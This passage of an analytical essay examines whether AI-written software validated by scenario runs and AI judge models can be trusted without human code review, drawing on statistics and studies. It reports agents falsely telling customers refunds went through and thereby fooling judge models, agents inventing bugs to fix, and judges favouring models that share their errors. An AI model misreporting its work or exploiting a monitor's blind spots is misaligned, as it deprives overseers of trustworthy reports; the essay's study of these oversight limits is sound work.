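StrongDM uses a model for this because much of its software contains AI agents, whose output varies. Suppose the access software uses an AI model to write the warning about Jira. The wording will differ each time, so a test that looks for a fixed phrase would reject good warnings. A judge model can accept any warning an administrator would understand, though it can also make mistakes.

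The satisfaction score pools these verdicts across all the scenarios. Say the factory runs each of the three scenarios ten times, lets the agents revise the code, and runs them again:

| Scenario | Runs | Satisfactory at first | Satisfactory after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaver | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Outage | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| Transfer | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| All | 30 | 24 (80%) | 29 (97%) |

At first, in three of the outage runs, the software tried Jira a few times and then stopped without alerting anyone, so Tom could still read the company's tickets the next morning. In another, it removed his access in time but never warned the administrator. In two of the transfer runs, it removed all of Priya's access and then restored some of it, which locked her out of Slack for twenty minutes. The factory feeds a sample of such results to the agents, which change the code and try again.

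After the revision, the score is 97%, and the one remaining failure is another night in which Tom can read the tickets. Someone who sees only the percentage may well release the software, but might decide not to after opening that trajectory. The recordings make this check possible, but people can rely on the score without doing it.

The fraction also depends on how often the factory runs each scenario. Suppose it had run the first version through the leaver scenario 80 times, with the same perfect results, and through the other two ten times each. Then 94 of the 100 runs would have been satisfactory, and the same code would have scored 94% instead of 80%.

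McCarthy doesn't say what satisfaction score is good enough. *The Principles* has the loop run until the hidden scenarios "pass (and stay passing)", which sounds all or nothing and is hard to reconcile with a fractional score. Stanford Law School's article points out that no industry standard defines a sufficient score, so the team can't take a number from elsewhere.

### What running the software can do that reading can't

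Running a scenario shows what the program does in the situation that somebody set up, whereas a person reading the code has to predict it. Reviewers usually make this prediction once, when a change comes in, but the factory can rerun every scenario after every change, including changes to code that nobody expected to affect access.

It can also do so on a scale that no team of readers could match. StrongDM reports running thousands of scenarios an hour. At 3,000 an hour, the thirty runs in the example would take 36 seconds. If a fault appears only when Okta and Jira respond in a certain order, a reader has to think of that order to find the fault, but a few thousand runs may produce it by chance.

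The simulated services let a team rehearse failures that would be too risky to cause on purpose in the real ones. The team can make Okta fail halfway through a mass layoff, or see what happens when the software wrongly locks out all 5,000 employees, then reset and replay the same conditions. McCarthy says engineers could always have built such copies, but they were so expensive that nobody proposed one to a manager. Agents have made them cheap enough to use every day, and teams that read their code could benefit from them too.

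Scenarios also test what users care about. A simulated customer with thousands of entries would have run into Basecamp 5's performance problems immediately, if someone had thought to create that customer.

Addy Osmani, a software engineer, makes a broader argument in *Human judgment doesn't leave the software factory. It relocates* (2026), which O'Reilly republished in September. He doesn't think people can realistically read everything that agents now write, but he says people still choose the problem and the architecture, set the quality bar, and decide which checks to trust and when the evidence is good enough to ship. In the access example, the judgement that once went into reading code would go into setting the five-minute limit, choosing the three stories, and deciding whether 97% is good enough.

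This describes well where people can still make decisions in a factory, but it doesn't defend StrongDM's second rule, because Osmani recommends that people keep reviewing code wherever automated checks are weak or the consequences are hard to measure. He gives the example of an agent that adds GitHub sign-in, finds that the screen has room for only three options, and drops one that customers were using, which the checks may not catch.

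He also admits that he once merged a feature for marking favourites after the tests had passed and it looked fine in his browser. A couple of days later, he wanted to adjust how it responded to a tap, but he couldn't explain how it worked and had to go through it step by step. He says he hadn't thought much about how to verify the feature, which is one of the decisions his argument leaves to people.

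### Willison's visit and his doubts

Simon Willison was among a small group of guests invited to see the factory in October 2025. The team was three months old and already had working demonstrations of its coding agent, its copies of half a dozen services and many simulated users. A screenshot of the imitation Slack shows invented employees, with Okta numbers as usernames, introducing themselves to their new colleagues. Willison called the factory "a glimpse of one potential future of software development".

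The copied services impressed him most. He also liked the hidden scenarios, which reminded him of aggressive testing by an outside quality team, which is expensive but effective. But this team was building software that manages user permissions, and security software was the last thing he would have expected anyone to make from unreviewed AI code. He thinks the most important question in software development is how to prove that a program works when agents have written both the program and its tests. He presents the scenarios as StrongDM's answer but doesn't say that they settle the question.

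Willison also finds the method far less interesting if it costs $1,000 a day per engineer, or about $20,000 a month. He gets by on a $200-a-month subscription, though he doesn't have a swarm of testers running around the clock. Cost matters for oversight too, because a team that can afford only a few dozen runs loses much of the method's advantage over reading the work.

Willison is an experienced and independent observer, so his account is good evidence that the system existed and ran. But a demonstration can't show how often the software failed its users over the following year.

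### StrongDM's sale and other versions of the factory

Delinea, which sells identity-security software, completed its purchase of StrongDM on 5 March, a month after McCarthy's article (Delinea, 2026). Delinea did not mention the factory in its announcement, so it is unclear whether the factory still operates. McCarthy has left, and a conference profile on Sched lists him as founder and chief executive of Diffusion, where he works on software factories for "high-consequence settings".

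StrongDM ID, an identity system that StrongDM's *Factory* lists among the things the AI team built, seems to have survived the sale. Two weeks after the purchase, Yubico (2026), which makes hardware security keys, announced that it would combine its keys with Delinea's platform and StrongDM ID. The combined product can stop an AI software factory at a risky step, such as a release to customers, until a particular person approves it with a physical key. This is a product for customers and may not reflect how StrongDM's own factory worked. Approval with a key also proves only that someone was present, not that they understood what they were approving.

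Chauhan's May 2026 essay is more cautious than the two rules. He prefers a hybrid in which obvious changes go straight through and "the scary stuff" waits for a human. His agents are also allowed to conclude that no change is needed, because an agent that has to produce something may invent a bug and then fix it. When they propose a change, they attach the failing run from before the change, the passing run from after it and a note of what remains uncertain. A reviewer can then judge whether the change does the right thing without examining every line.

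Other companies also involve people at particular points in the process. At CircleCI, which sells tools for testing and releasing software, an engineer approves a plan before agents write, test and review the code. Webster (2026) reports in *How we built a software factory that builds itself* that the company's review agent has approved nearly 3,900 of more than 5,000 changes. Osmani reports that the web-hosting company Vercel labels each run "success", "flawed", "blocked" or "manual", and ships only the successes. *Designing Software for Software Factories* recommends feeding every human review back into the system, so that people's corrections become rules and they can gradually stop reading the work.

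### What is known about results

StrongDM's published description gives no defect rate or incident count, so outsiders can't tell whether its software was better or worse than code that people had reviewed. CircleCI reports nearly eight times as many merged changes a week in the factory's own repositories, and says the median time to merge in one of them fell from almost a day to under an hour. These figures measure speed, not how many of the changes were faulty.

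The clearest report of failure comes from Dex Horthy, co-founder of HumanLayer. He ran a software factory for about four months in which nobody looked at the code. *Software Factories, Light and Dark* (Osmani, 2026) reports that it ended in a major failure and that finding the cause took painstaking debugging by hand. Horthy blames how developers train the models. PostHog's *Can software factories actually work?* quotes his argument that training rewards code for passing tests but does not penalize it for making a codebase harder to maintain. This is one team's experience, and HumanLayer is developing products for software factories.

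In July and August 2026, Undo, a company that sells debugging tools, surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British firms about AI-written code in general. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that 81% said their organisation had had an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. According to the same survey, 35% of AI-generated code reached production before engineers fully understood it. The results are less alarming than they sound, because a large firm needs only one incident in six months to count among the 81%, and there is no comparable figure for code that people wrote. Undo also sells a remedy for the problem.

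Twill, a hiring marketplace with two engineers, has published the most useful numbers. Cate Huston's *Is the software factory working?* (2026) counts hotfixes, which are extra releases for problems serious enough to need fixing the same day. Her later article, *What validation looks like in a two-person software factory* (2026), extends the count to November. Merged changes rose from 31 in April to 931 in November. August, when the new platform launched, had eight hotfixes, seven of which repaired defects. September had one hotfix. October had four, two of which repaired defects, and November had four, one of which repaired a defect.

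One urgent defect in a month with 931 changes is a good result, and it suggests that a small team can ship a lot of agent-written code without constant emergencies. It is weaker evidence that watching scores works, because Twill doesn't rely on a score. Its agents must break each bug fix on purpose and show that a named test then fails, which would expose a test that passes whatever the code does. Thousands of other checks either pass or fail, and many of the rules behind them were written after a bug or a near miss. Running all these checks regularly costs more than the AI that writes the code.

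People at Twill still look at some of the work. They approve database changes, compare how screens look before a release, check how many records a database update will touch, and sign in afterwards to click through the live product. By September, 36% of changes were additions to the checks and other guardrails, up from 12% in April. Huston writes that with one or two more developers, the arrangement "would need rethinking".

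## What a set of scenarios can establish about failures

Twill's hotfix counts record defects found after release. A team that watches a satisfaction score wants to predict such defects before release, from runs against simulated services. To keep the statistics simple, we can assume for now that the judge model never makes a mistake and the agents never game the score.

Even then, the score is only an estimate of how often the software will fail real users, because it comes from simulated ones.

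### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the software fails in a fraction p of runs, and each run is independent of the others. One run succeeds with probability 1 − p, so n runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5% and solve for p:

- (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
- n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
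- p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. After 3,000 clean runs, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about 1 in 1,000. The approximation slightly overstates the limit when there are few runs. *Physical AI*, a 2026 survey of robotics research, gives the exact limit after n clean runs as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or 13.9% after 20 runs and 5.8% after 50.

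The limit means that if the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000 or higher, a record this clean would occur at most about 5% of the time. The true rate may be lower, and the software may never fail. Drug-safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

A few failures raise the upper limit on the true failure rate further. After revision, the invented access-removal software satisfied its users in 29 of 30 runs, a score of 97%. Even if those runs had been independent, the true failure rate could still be nearly 15%.

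A clean record is still useful evidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same arithmetic to tests for harmful answers from AI models and argues against dismissing them. A system that fails 1% of the time has less than a 5% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure. If the system fails once in 10,000 runs, the tester needs 29,956 runs to keep the chance of wrongly passing it below 5%. Kaur treats 100,000 trials as the feasible limit for a tester. A software factory that runs 3,000 scenarios an hour would reach that limit in about 33 hours.

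But a clean record applies only to the version of the software that was tested. If an agent rewrites part of the code after the 3,000th run, the count strictly speaking starts again from zero. The change may well be small enough that most of the old evidence still applies, but people who don't read the code have to take its size and reach on trust.

### Repeated runs of one scenario

The 3/n rule assumes that runs are independent, but when a factory runs the same scenario a hundred times, the runs aren't independent. If Maria loses her access correctly in the first run, she will probably lose it correctly in the next 99, because the software goes through much the same steps each time.

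Statisticians describe this similarity with a correlation, ρ. At ρ = 0, a repeat is as informative as a run of a new scenario. At ρ = 1, all runs of a scenario end the same way, and repeats add nothing. With n runs in total and m runs per scenario, the record is worth roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent runs. Take 100 scenarios, 100 runs of each, and ρ = 0.3. The divisor is 1 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.7, so the 10,000 runs are worth about 326. If all of them are clean, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.9%, while someone who treated them as independent would have put it at 0.03%.

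The same 10,000 runs are worth much more when the team spreads them over more scenarios:

| Scenarios | Runs of each | Worth in independent runs (ρ = 0.3) | Upper limit after a clean record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 2,703 | 0.11% |
| 100 | 100 | 326 | 0.92% |

However many times the team repeats its 100 scenarios, the results can never be worth more than 100/ρ, or about 333, independent runs. Running each scenario ten times already gives the equivalent of 270. After that, the team learns much more by writing another scenario than by rerunning the existing ones.

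Kaur warns that this correction is only a rule of thumb and prefers a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary from one scenario to the next. With the figures above, such a model gives a limit of about 0.3%, which is lower than 0.9% but still ten times the naive answer.

A team with a perfect score can't estimate ρ, because measuring how strongly failures cluster requires some failures. The team has to use a value from earlier versions or guess.

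Published results often leave out what readers need to make the correction. Kaur's example is Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model, which says that 4 of 328 test prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, but the report doesn't say how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers can't work out how often a user would have received one.

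### Scenarios and real use

Software engineers call the pattern of real use an operational profile. It describes how often users do each thing, and under what conditions. A failure rate measured in tests applies to real use only if the tests follow that profile reasonably closely.

Suppose none of the access-removal scenarios involves a contractor, and the software ignores contractors because Okta lists them in a separate group. The team records 10,000 clean runs, then sells the software to a company where half of the people who leave are contractors. There, the software fails in half of all cases. Kaur shows mathematically that without an assumption linking the tests to real use, a clean record puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use.

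Kaur also measured a gap between test prompts and real queries. On one measure of similarity, the prompts in two widely used sets of harmful requests scored 0.18 when compared with one another and 0.057 when compared with 9,089 queries from real users. Kaur acknowledges that some of this gap is intentional, because the tests imitate attackers and the queries came from ordinary use.

A team with an existing product can make its scenarios more like real use by drawing them from records of what customers do. For a new product it has to guess, and customers may change their habits once they have the software. Finding faults and measuring how often they occur also call for different mixes of scenarios. A tester looking for faults will sensibly simulate a Jira outage far more often than Jira really fails, so the average over those runs won't estimate how often customers will have trouble unless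 the team reweights each scenario by how common it is in practice.

The state in which a test begins matters too. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines tests of whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous multi-step task. Testers often start the agent at the beginning of each step and record whether it succeeds. In one example, the agent fails all ten attempts at each of four steps. This record supports a claim of low risk over 169 later attempts if every failure in real use sends the agent back to the start of the task, but over only 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

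Ordinary software has a similar difficulty. A factory can reset its simulated services before each run, so the company Maria leaves always has clean accounts and groups. A real company has years of half-deleted accounts and renamed groups, and each partial failure adds more clutter.

### What a simulated service leaves out

According to McCarthy, StrongDM's copies reproduce the "APIs, edge cases, and observable behaviors" of the services. That covers a lot, but an agent can copy a behaviour only if someone has already documented or observed it.

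The copies also free the team from the real services' usage limits, but customers' software still faces those limits. In a mass layoff, the software might send Slack 5,000 requests within a minute, and Slack might refuse most of them. Unless the team builds the limits into the copy and tests against them, every run of the layoff scenario will succeed.

More runs don't average out errors of this kind, because every run uses the same copy of Slack and repeats any wrong assumption built into it. As the runs add up, the 3/n rule gives a tighter limit on how often the software fails with the copy, but the team still doesn't know how often it fails with the real Slack.

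Running a small share of the scenarios against the real services would help. A few dozen runs can't establish a low failure rate, but they can expose a difference between the real and simulated services that shows up every time. Differences that appear only under heavy load or after months of use will probably go undetected.

### Failures that an average hides

The satisfaction score counts every unsatisfactory run equally. Suppose one version of the access software fails in 100 of 10,000 runs, each time by sending the administrator a confusing message. A second version also fails in 100 runs, but in one of them it deletes the company's entire Google Drive. Both score 99%. A third version whose only failure is deleting the drive in one run would score 99.99%, and someone comparing percentages would choose it over the first.

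*Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) reports on four robot skills that each succeeded in 96–97% of runs. Those success rates could not show how often each skill's runs ended in a safety abort, such as when the robot left its workspace. In a retest on 300 new layouts, one skill almost never aborted, another did so in about 1% of runs, and the other two in 3–4%.

The obvious remedy, counting serious failures separately and requiring that there be none, is unreliable when such failures are rare. The robotics researchers had this rule for an exam of 100 runs, and they calculate that a skill with a true abort rate of 1% would pass it 37% of the time. A good skill can also fail by chance. In the original exam, the skill that almost never aborted had one abort, the same number as the skill with the 1% rate.

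It is still useful to count serious failures separately, because a person can open each one and look at it. But the acceptable rate for a deleted drive is far lower than for a confusing message, so the team needs many more runs without a deletion to show that the rate is low enough. Those runs must also use scenarios in which the software could realistically delete the drive, because even a thousand runs that involve only Slack provide no evidence about deletions.

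### Qualities that no run displays

Two programs can behave identically in every scenario even if one has a single piece of code for displaying dates and the other has twenty. A perfect judge would give both full marks, although the second is much harder to change.

Maintainability is how easily a program can be changed. Running scenarios on the current version can't measure it, because it concerns changes nobody has requested yet. A team could test it indirectly by having an agent make a series of typical changes and counting how many existing scenarios each one breaks. This would measure how easily agents can maintain the code, which may be enough until a person has to maintain it.

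Some other properties of a program don't affect anything the simulated user sees. The program may contain code copied from a project whose licence forbids commercial use, or a password that a programmer would spot in the source file. Automatic scanners can find many such problems by examining the code, which is useful to a team that doesn't want to read it, but their findings don't enter the satisfaction score.

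### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

Engineers argued about the limits of testing long before AI models wrote software. Aviation authorities expect a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Testing on ten thousand computers in parallel would still take 34 years.

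Ricky Butler and George Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no statistical method could get around this. They found that models that extrapolate from how quickly testers find and fix faults still required far too much testing. They also considered running several separately written versions of a program together, so that one version's mistake would not matter. The reliability calculation then depends on the versions failing independently. Experiments had given reason to doubt that they do, and proving it at such low failure rates would also take an impossible amount of testing. Versions written by copies of the same AI model would presumably be even more likely to share mistakes.

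In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what it is reasonable to believe after a period without failures. With no other information to start from, someone who sees a program run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it about an even chance of running for another 1,000. The failure-free time they can expect therefore grows only roughly in proportion to the failure-free time they have already seen.

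Most business software doesn't need a failure rate anywhere near as low as one in a billion hours. To establish a limit of one failure in a million runs, a factory needs three million independent runs without a failure, which takes about six weeks at 3,000 runs an hour. Doing that many runs is feasible, but the team would also have to find enough different scenarios and keep the code unchanged throughout.

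Defenders of testing can also reply that nobody relies on tests alone, since a team may have prior evidence that its software is sound, such as a simple design, a mathematical proof of its critical part, or a good record with similar products. Suppose this evidence makes the team 90% sure that a certain fault is absent. If the fault would cause a failure in 1 run in 1,000, then 3,000 clean runs reduce the remaining doubt from 10% to about 0.6%. If it would cause a failure in only 1 run in 100,000, the same runs reduce the doubt only to 9.7%. For rare faults, nearly all the confidence has to come from the prior evidence, and a team that stops reading its code loses one source of it. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that combining different kinds of evidence helps, but they didn't think it helps enough to reach the levels that the most critical systems require.

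Staged release is probably the better reply for ordinary software. The team gives a new version to 1% of customers, waits, and then extends it to more. These customers are using the real services, so the stage avoids many of the problems with scenarios and simulations. A failure affects few people, and the team can withdraw the version. By Littlewood and Strigini's reasoning, each stage without a failure justifies moderate confidence in a next stage of about the same size. However, this works only if the early stages include the conditions that cause the failure.

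### The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

In July 2026, Microsoft installed a Windows fix on the gateway servers that connect customers to Exchange Online, its email service, and to much of Microsoft 365. The fix had passed load tests, and it ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. On 12 November it brought down email for most of a day and disrupted other services, including Teams and SharePoint.

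The fix contained a defect that made parts of a Windows process wait for one another under heavy load, until the server ran out of processing power and memory. Microsoft (2026) explains in its final incident report, dated 20 November, that three conditions together triggered the defect: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, Teams traffic had moved to the Exchange gateways, and North American traffic was at its peak. Even together, these conditions were within the normal operating range. In its preliminary report, the company had blamed the lost capacity, nearly 14% of the total, on an unrelated fault the day before.

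As servers stopped responding, automatic systems moved their traffic to healthy ones, which then failed in the same way. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive at the worst point.

Microsoft's tests missed the defect because the simulated traffic didn't match what the servers later received and the test machines were too weak. The Straits Times' *Microsoft bug undetected since July triggered worldwide outage* (2026) explains that the company usually tests on older, less powerful hardware, on the theory that the weakest machines will fail first. This defect did more damage on newer machines with more processor cores. The theory was sensible, and a team writing scenarios could easily have made the same choice.

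Staged release didn't help either. Microsoft tries changes on small parts of its network before installing them everywhere, but the combination of conditions didn't arise at that stage or for months afterwards. The servers handled an enormous number of connections in that time, and anyone applying the 3/n formula to that number would have calculated a tiny failure rate, which would have been correct for the loads handled so far.

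Microsoft called the outage "not related to cyber or AI / agents" in a 13 November statement, which Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365* reproduces. The case also does not show that direct inspection would have done better. Code review has long been routine at Microsoft, so somebody probably read the fix before July, and a fault that depends on timing and the number of processor cores is hard to spot by reading the code.

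The long quiet period also made the repair harder. Microsoft's usual tools for undoing a change work on recent updates, and this one was months old. According to Constantin, engineers had to work out which code was at fault before they could write a new update that returned the Windows code to its previous state.

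## How reliable a score is when an AI model does the judging

Judge models make mistakes, which go straight into the satisfaction score, and running more scenarios doesn't remove them.

### From trajectory to verdict

The judge model receives the scenario, the trajectory, instructions and usually some criteria for success. It typically writes a few lines of reasoning and then a verdict of pass or fail. In the leaver scenario, it would look for Maria's attempts to sign in at 17:05 and pass the run if all of them failed.

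The judge may fail good work, for example by rejecting a clear warning to the administrator because it lacks a ticket number that nobody asked for. It may also pass bad work, for example by accepting the software's message that Maria is locked out when the log shows her opening a file. A false fail wastes money because the agents then try to repair software that works. A false pass matters more for oversight because nobody then has a reason to open the trajectory.

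Whether an AI judge more often rejects correct work or accepts faulty work depends on the judge and the task. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) documents models that reject correct code for not meeting requirements nobody had stated. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes a test in which twelve models judged hardware designs. Each model rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct designs, and all but one accepted at most 3.5% of the faulty ones.

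Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, found nearly the reverse in ordinary software. Three judges read 250 problem reports from open-source projects and the fixes that 35 coding agents had proposed. The projects' own tests determined which fixes were correct. For the median agent, two of the judges approved about 66% of the fixes that failed the tests, and the third approved 40%. The judges rejected 10–22% of the fixes that worked. They saw only the report and the fix and couldn't run anything, so a judge that saw the agent's full trajectory might do better.

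But giving the judge a full trajectory doesn't always help. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied customer-service agents that tell a customer a refund has gone through when the database shows no refund. The agents' confident closing messages misled five judge models, each tested with several sets of instructions, and the judges could barely tell these runs from real successes. Given one of each, even the best combination of model and instructions would have picked out the failure at most 65% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

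### What the mistakes do to the score

Let p be the true satisfaction rate, s the share of good runs that the judge passes, and f the share of bad runs that it passes. On average,

observed score = s·p + f·(1 − p)

Take a judge with s = 0.95 and f = 0.40, the lowest of the three false-pass rates in Li's study:

| True rate p | Good runs passed | Bad runs passed | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|
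| 0.90 | 0.855 | 0.040 | 0.895 |
| 0.80 | 0.760 | 0.080 | 0.840 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.400 |

Suppose an AI judge passes a share s = 0.95 of the work that succeeds and a share f = 0.40 of the work that fails, so software that never worked would still score 0.40. When the true success rate is 0.90, the score is 0.895, because the judge's false passes almost offset its false fails. If an update then doubles the number of failures, the true rate falls to 0.80, but the score falls only to 0.84. A team that investigates when the score drops by six points would not investigate this update. The score changes by only s − f, or 0.55, times as much as the true rate.

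### Correcting the score with human labels

A team that knows s and f can solve the formula for p:

p = (observed score − f) / (s − f)

An observed 0.84 gives the correct value, (0.84 − 0.40) / 0.55 = 0.80. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to judge models in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. To estimate s and f, people label a sample of trajectories and compare their labels with the judge's verdicts.

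Suppose people label 200 random runs of the software whose true rate is 0.80, and find about 160 good and 40 bad. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, the corrected score is then 80% plus or minus 7 points, even if the judge has scored many thousands of runs. Using the 200 human labels alone would give a margin of 5.5 points. The corrected score has a wider margin here because it relies heavily on f, which is estimated from only 40 bad runs.

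Better methods exist, and the most dependable one in Fiedler's (2026) *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* was a version of prediction-powered inference, which starts from the human labels and uses the judge's verdicts to refine the estimate. In this example, it would cut the margin to about 4.4 points, the same as labelling about 310 runs instead of 200. That is a useful improvement, but people would still have to label the 200 runs. Using the judge would reduce the labelling far more if the team could reuse its old labels for each new version of the software.

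### Why the correction expires

Reusing old labels works only if s and f stay the same. They may change when the supplier updates the judge model, but a team can deal with that by keeping its labelled trajectories and running the new judge on them. A change in the software is harder to handle because the old trajectories don't show how the judge will treat the new ones.

In Li's study, the strictest judge passed 2% of one agent's failed fixes and 69% of another's. The judges passed a larger share of failed fixes from better agents, with a rank correlation of about 0.82 when Li compared agents on the same problems. Better agents' failed fixes presumably look more plausible, though the study can't establish the reason. The projects' tests are also imperfect, since they may reject a fix that a person would accept.

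Suppose a stronger coding agent takes over the access-removal software, and f rises from 0.40 to 0.60 while the true rate stays at 0.80. The score rises from 0.84 to 0.88. Correcting both scores with the old values of s and f changes them to 0.80 and 0.87, which makes the apparent improvement larger even though the true rate hasn't changed. When Li compared new versions of agents with their predecessors, the judges' raw scores misstated the difference by 3.8 points on average. Correcting the scores with the old version's error rates raised the average error to 19.5 points.

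Correcting a judge's scores with the same error rates for two models can make the worse model appear better. Fiedler compared two models on biology questions, where Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. After this correction, one judge's scores put Gemma 33 points behind, with a margin of error too small to allow for a Gemma lead.

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends having people audit a random sample of the current system's runs. This is sound advice, but agents in a factory may rewrite the code many times a day, and nobody is going to label 200 runs after each change.

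### The circularity objection

Stanford Law School's article on StrongDM raises the more basic objection that the same class of technology writes the code and decides whether it works, so the code and the verdict may rest on the same mistaken assumptions.

Suppose the coding agent writes no code to close open Slack sessions because it mistakenly treats deactivating an Okta account as enough to close them. Maria is still reading messages on her phone at 17:20. A judge that makes the same mistake may notice the activity in the log and attribute it to a recording delay. For this fault, f is close to 1, whatever its average value.

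The objection is weaker when the trajectory plainly shows the failure. If Maria opens the finance folder, the judge doesn't need to understand why the software gave her access. The objection is strongest when the judge has to know what should have happened.

There is good evidence that models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even if different companies had built them. The comparison with random choice somewhat exaggerates the effect, because question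 writers choose wrong answers that people find plausible too.

Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others. Each model used as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked mistakes they shared as correct.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine AI judges mark 39 models' written answers to 8,707 hard questions without an answer key. They separately measured how much each judge's mistakes overlapped with each model's, beyond what their accuracy would predict. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes were more like their own, even after controlling for accuracy (partial correlations between 0.35 and 0.65). One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%, although on the multiple-choice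 version the Llama model had scored 51% and the Qwen model 41%.

Goel and colleagues also found that, across 130 models, more capable models made more similar mistakes. This is a correlation among models that are now old, and it comes from exam questions, which are very different from trajectories. Still, the trend suggests that better models won't make the objection go away.

### Anthropic's success rate

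In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that its own coding agent, Claude, succeeded in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude judge counts a session as a success only if the agent clearly succeeded at the user's tasks without needing corrections.

This criterion depends partly on what the engineer did, so the figure doesn't rest only on one Claude's opinion of another. But engineers don't correct faults they haven't noticed. The note beside the chart gives no error rates for the judge. Claude also became more capable over those months, and in Li's data greater capability was associated with more false passes.

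Even so, only a large shift could account for the whole rise. If s had stayed at 0.95 while f went from 0.10 to 0.40, the true rate would still have climbed from about 19% to 65%. The improvement is therefore probably real, although the true rate itself remains uncertain.

Another of Anthropic's figures is more exposed to favouritism, because the judge was a Claude model choosing between a Claude model's suggestion and a person's. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had led a session off course and asked Claude models what they would have done next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time.

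### Panels of judges, and 27 programmers

Adding more judges helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences, each labelled by 100 people, and asked how the sentences in each pair were related, for instance whether one followed from the other or contradicted it. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The formula that discounts repeated runs of one scenario also applies here: 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2, so the nine judges were worth about two independent ones.

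All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on less than one. When the nine were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time. Smarter ways of combining their votes barely helped. Some of these errors may be defensible readings, since "wrong" means disagreeing with most of the 100 people, who often disagreed among themselves. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a project on labelling e-commerce data, 21 judge set-ups were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, though the panel still outperformed each of its members.

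People don't make independent mistakes either. John Knight and Nancy Leveson showed this for programmers in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of one program, which decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million test inputs. Six versions never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. But on 1,255 inputs at least two versions failed, roughly ten times as many as expected if failures were independent, and on two of those inputs eight versions failed.

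The programmers had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem, such as awkward cases in the geometry. A human reviewer may also make mistakes on the difficult parts, so replacing the judge model with a person would reduce the circularity but not remove it.

### Making the judge more independent

The obvious remedy is to use a judge from a different model family. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* They found that results improved more when a model checked answers from another family than when it checked its own or those of a closely related model. The gains were largest on mathematical and logical problems.

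Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested whether two different models find more errors than one model reviewing twice, using 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts that a Claude model had written. One review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 57% of the errors, while two reviews by Claude found 43%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so the mixed pair may have beaten Claude alone only because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer. The test was small, and the mixed pair still missed 65 errors.

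Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why changing families may achieve so little. If two judges have false-pass rates f₁ and f₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the probability that both pass a bad run is

f₁f₂ + ρ√(f₁(1 − f₁)·f₂(1 − f₂))

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true and false statements, reading the verdicts from the models' internal activity. Errors were less correlated between models from different families (0.26) than between models from the same family (0.36). Yet both models in a mixed-family pair accepted 8.9% of the false statements, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. With a second way of reading the verdicts, mixed-family pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

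The formula also suggests that making one judge more accurate would help more than making the two less correlated. If both judges pass 25% of bad runs, lowering their correlation ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share that gets past both from 13% to 11%. Halving one judge's false-pass rate instead reduces it to about 8%. A team choosing a second judge should therefore consider its accuracy before its model family.

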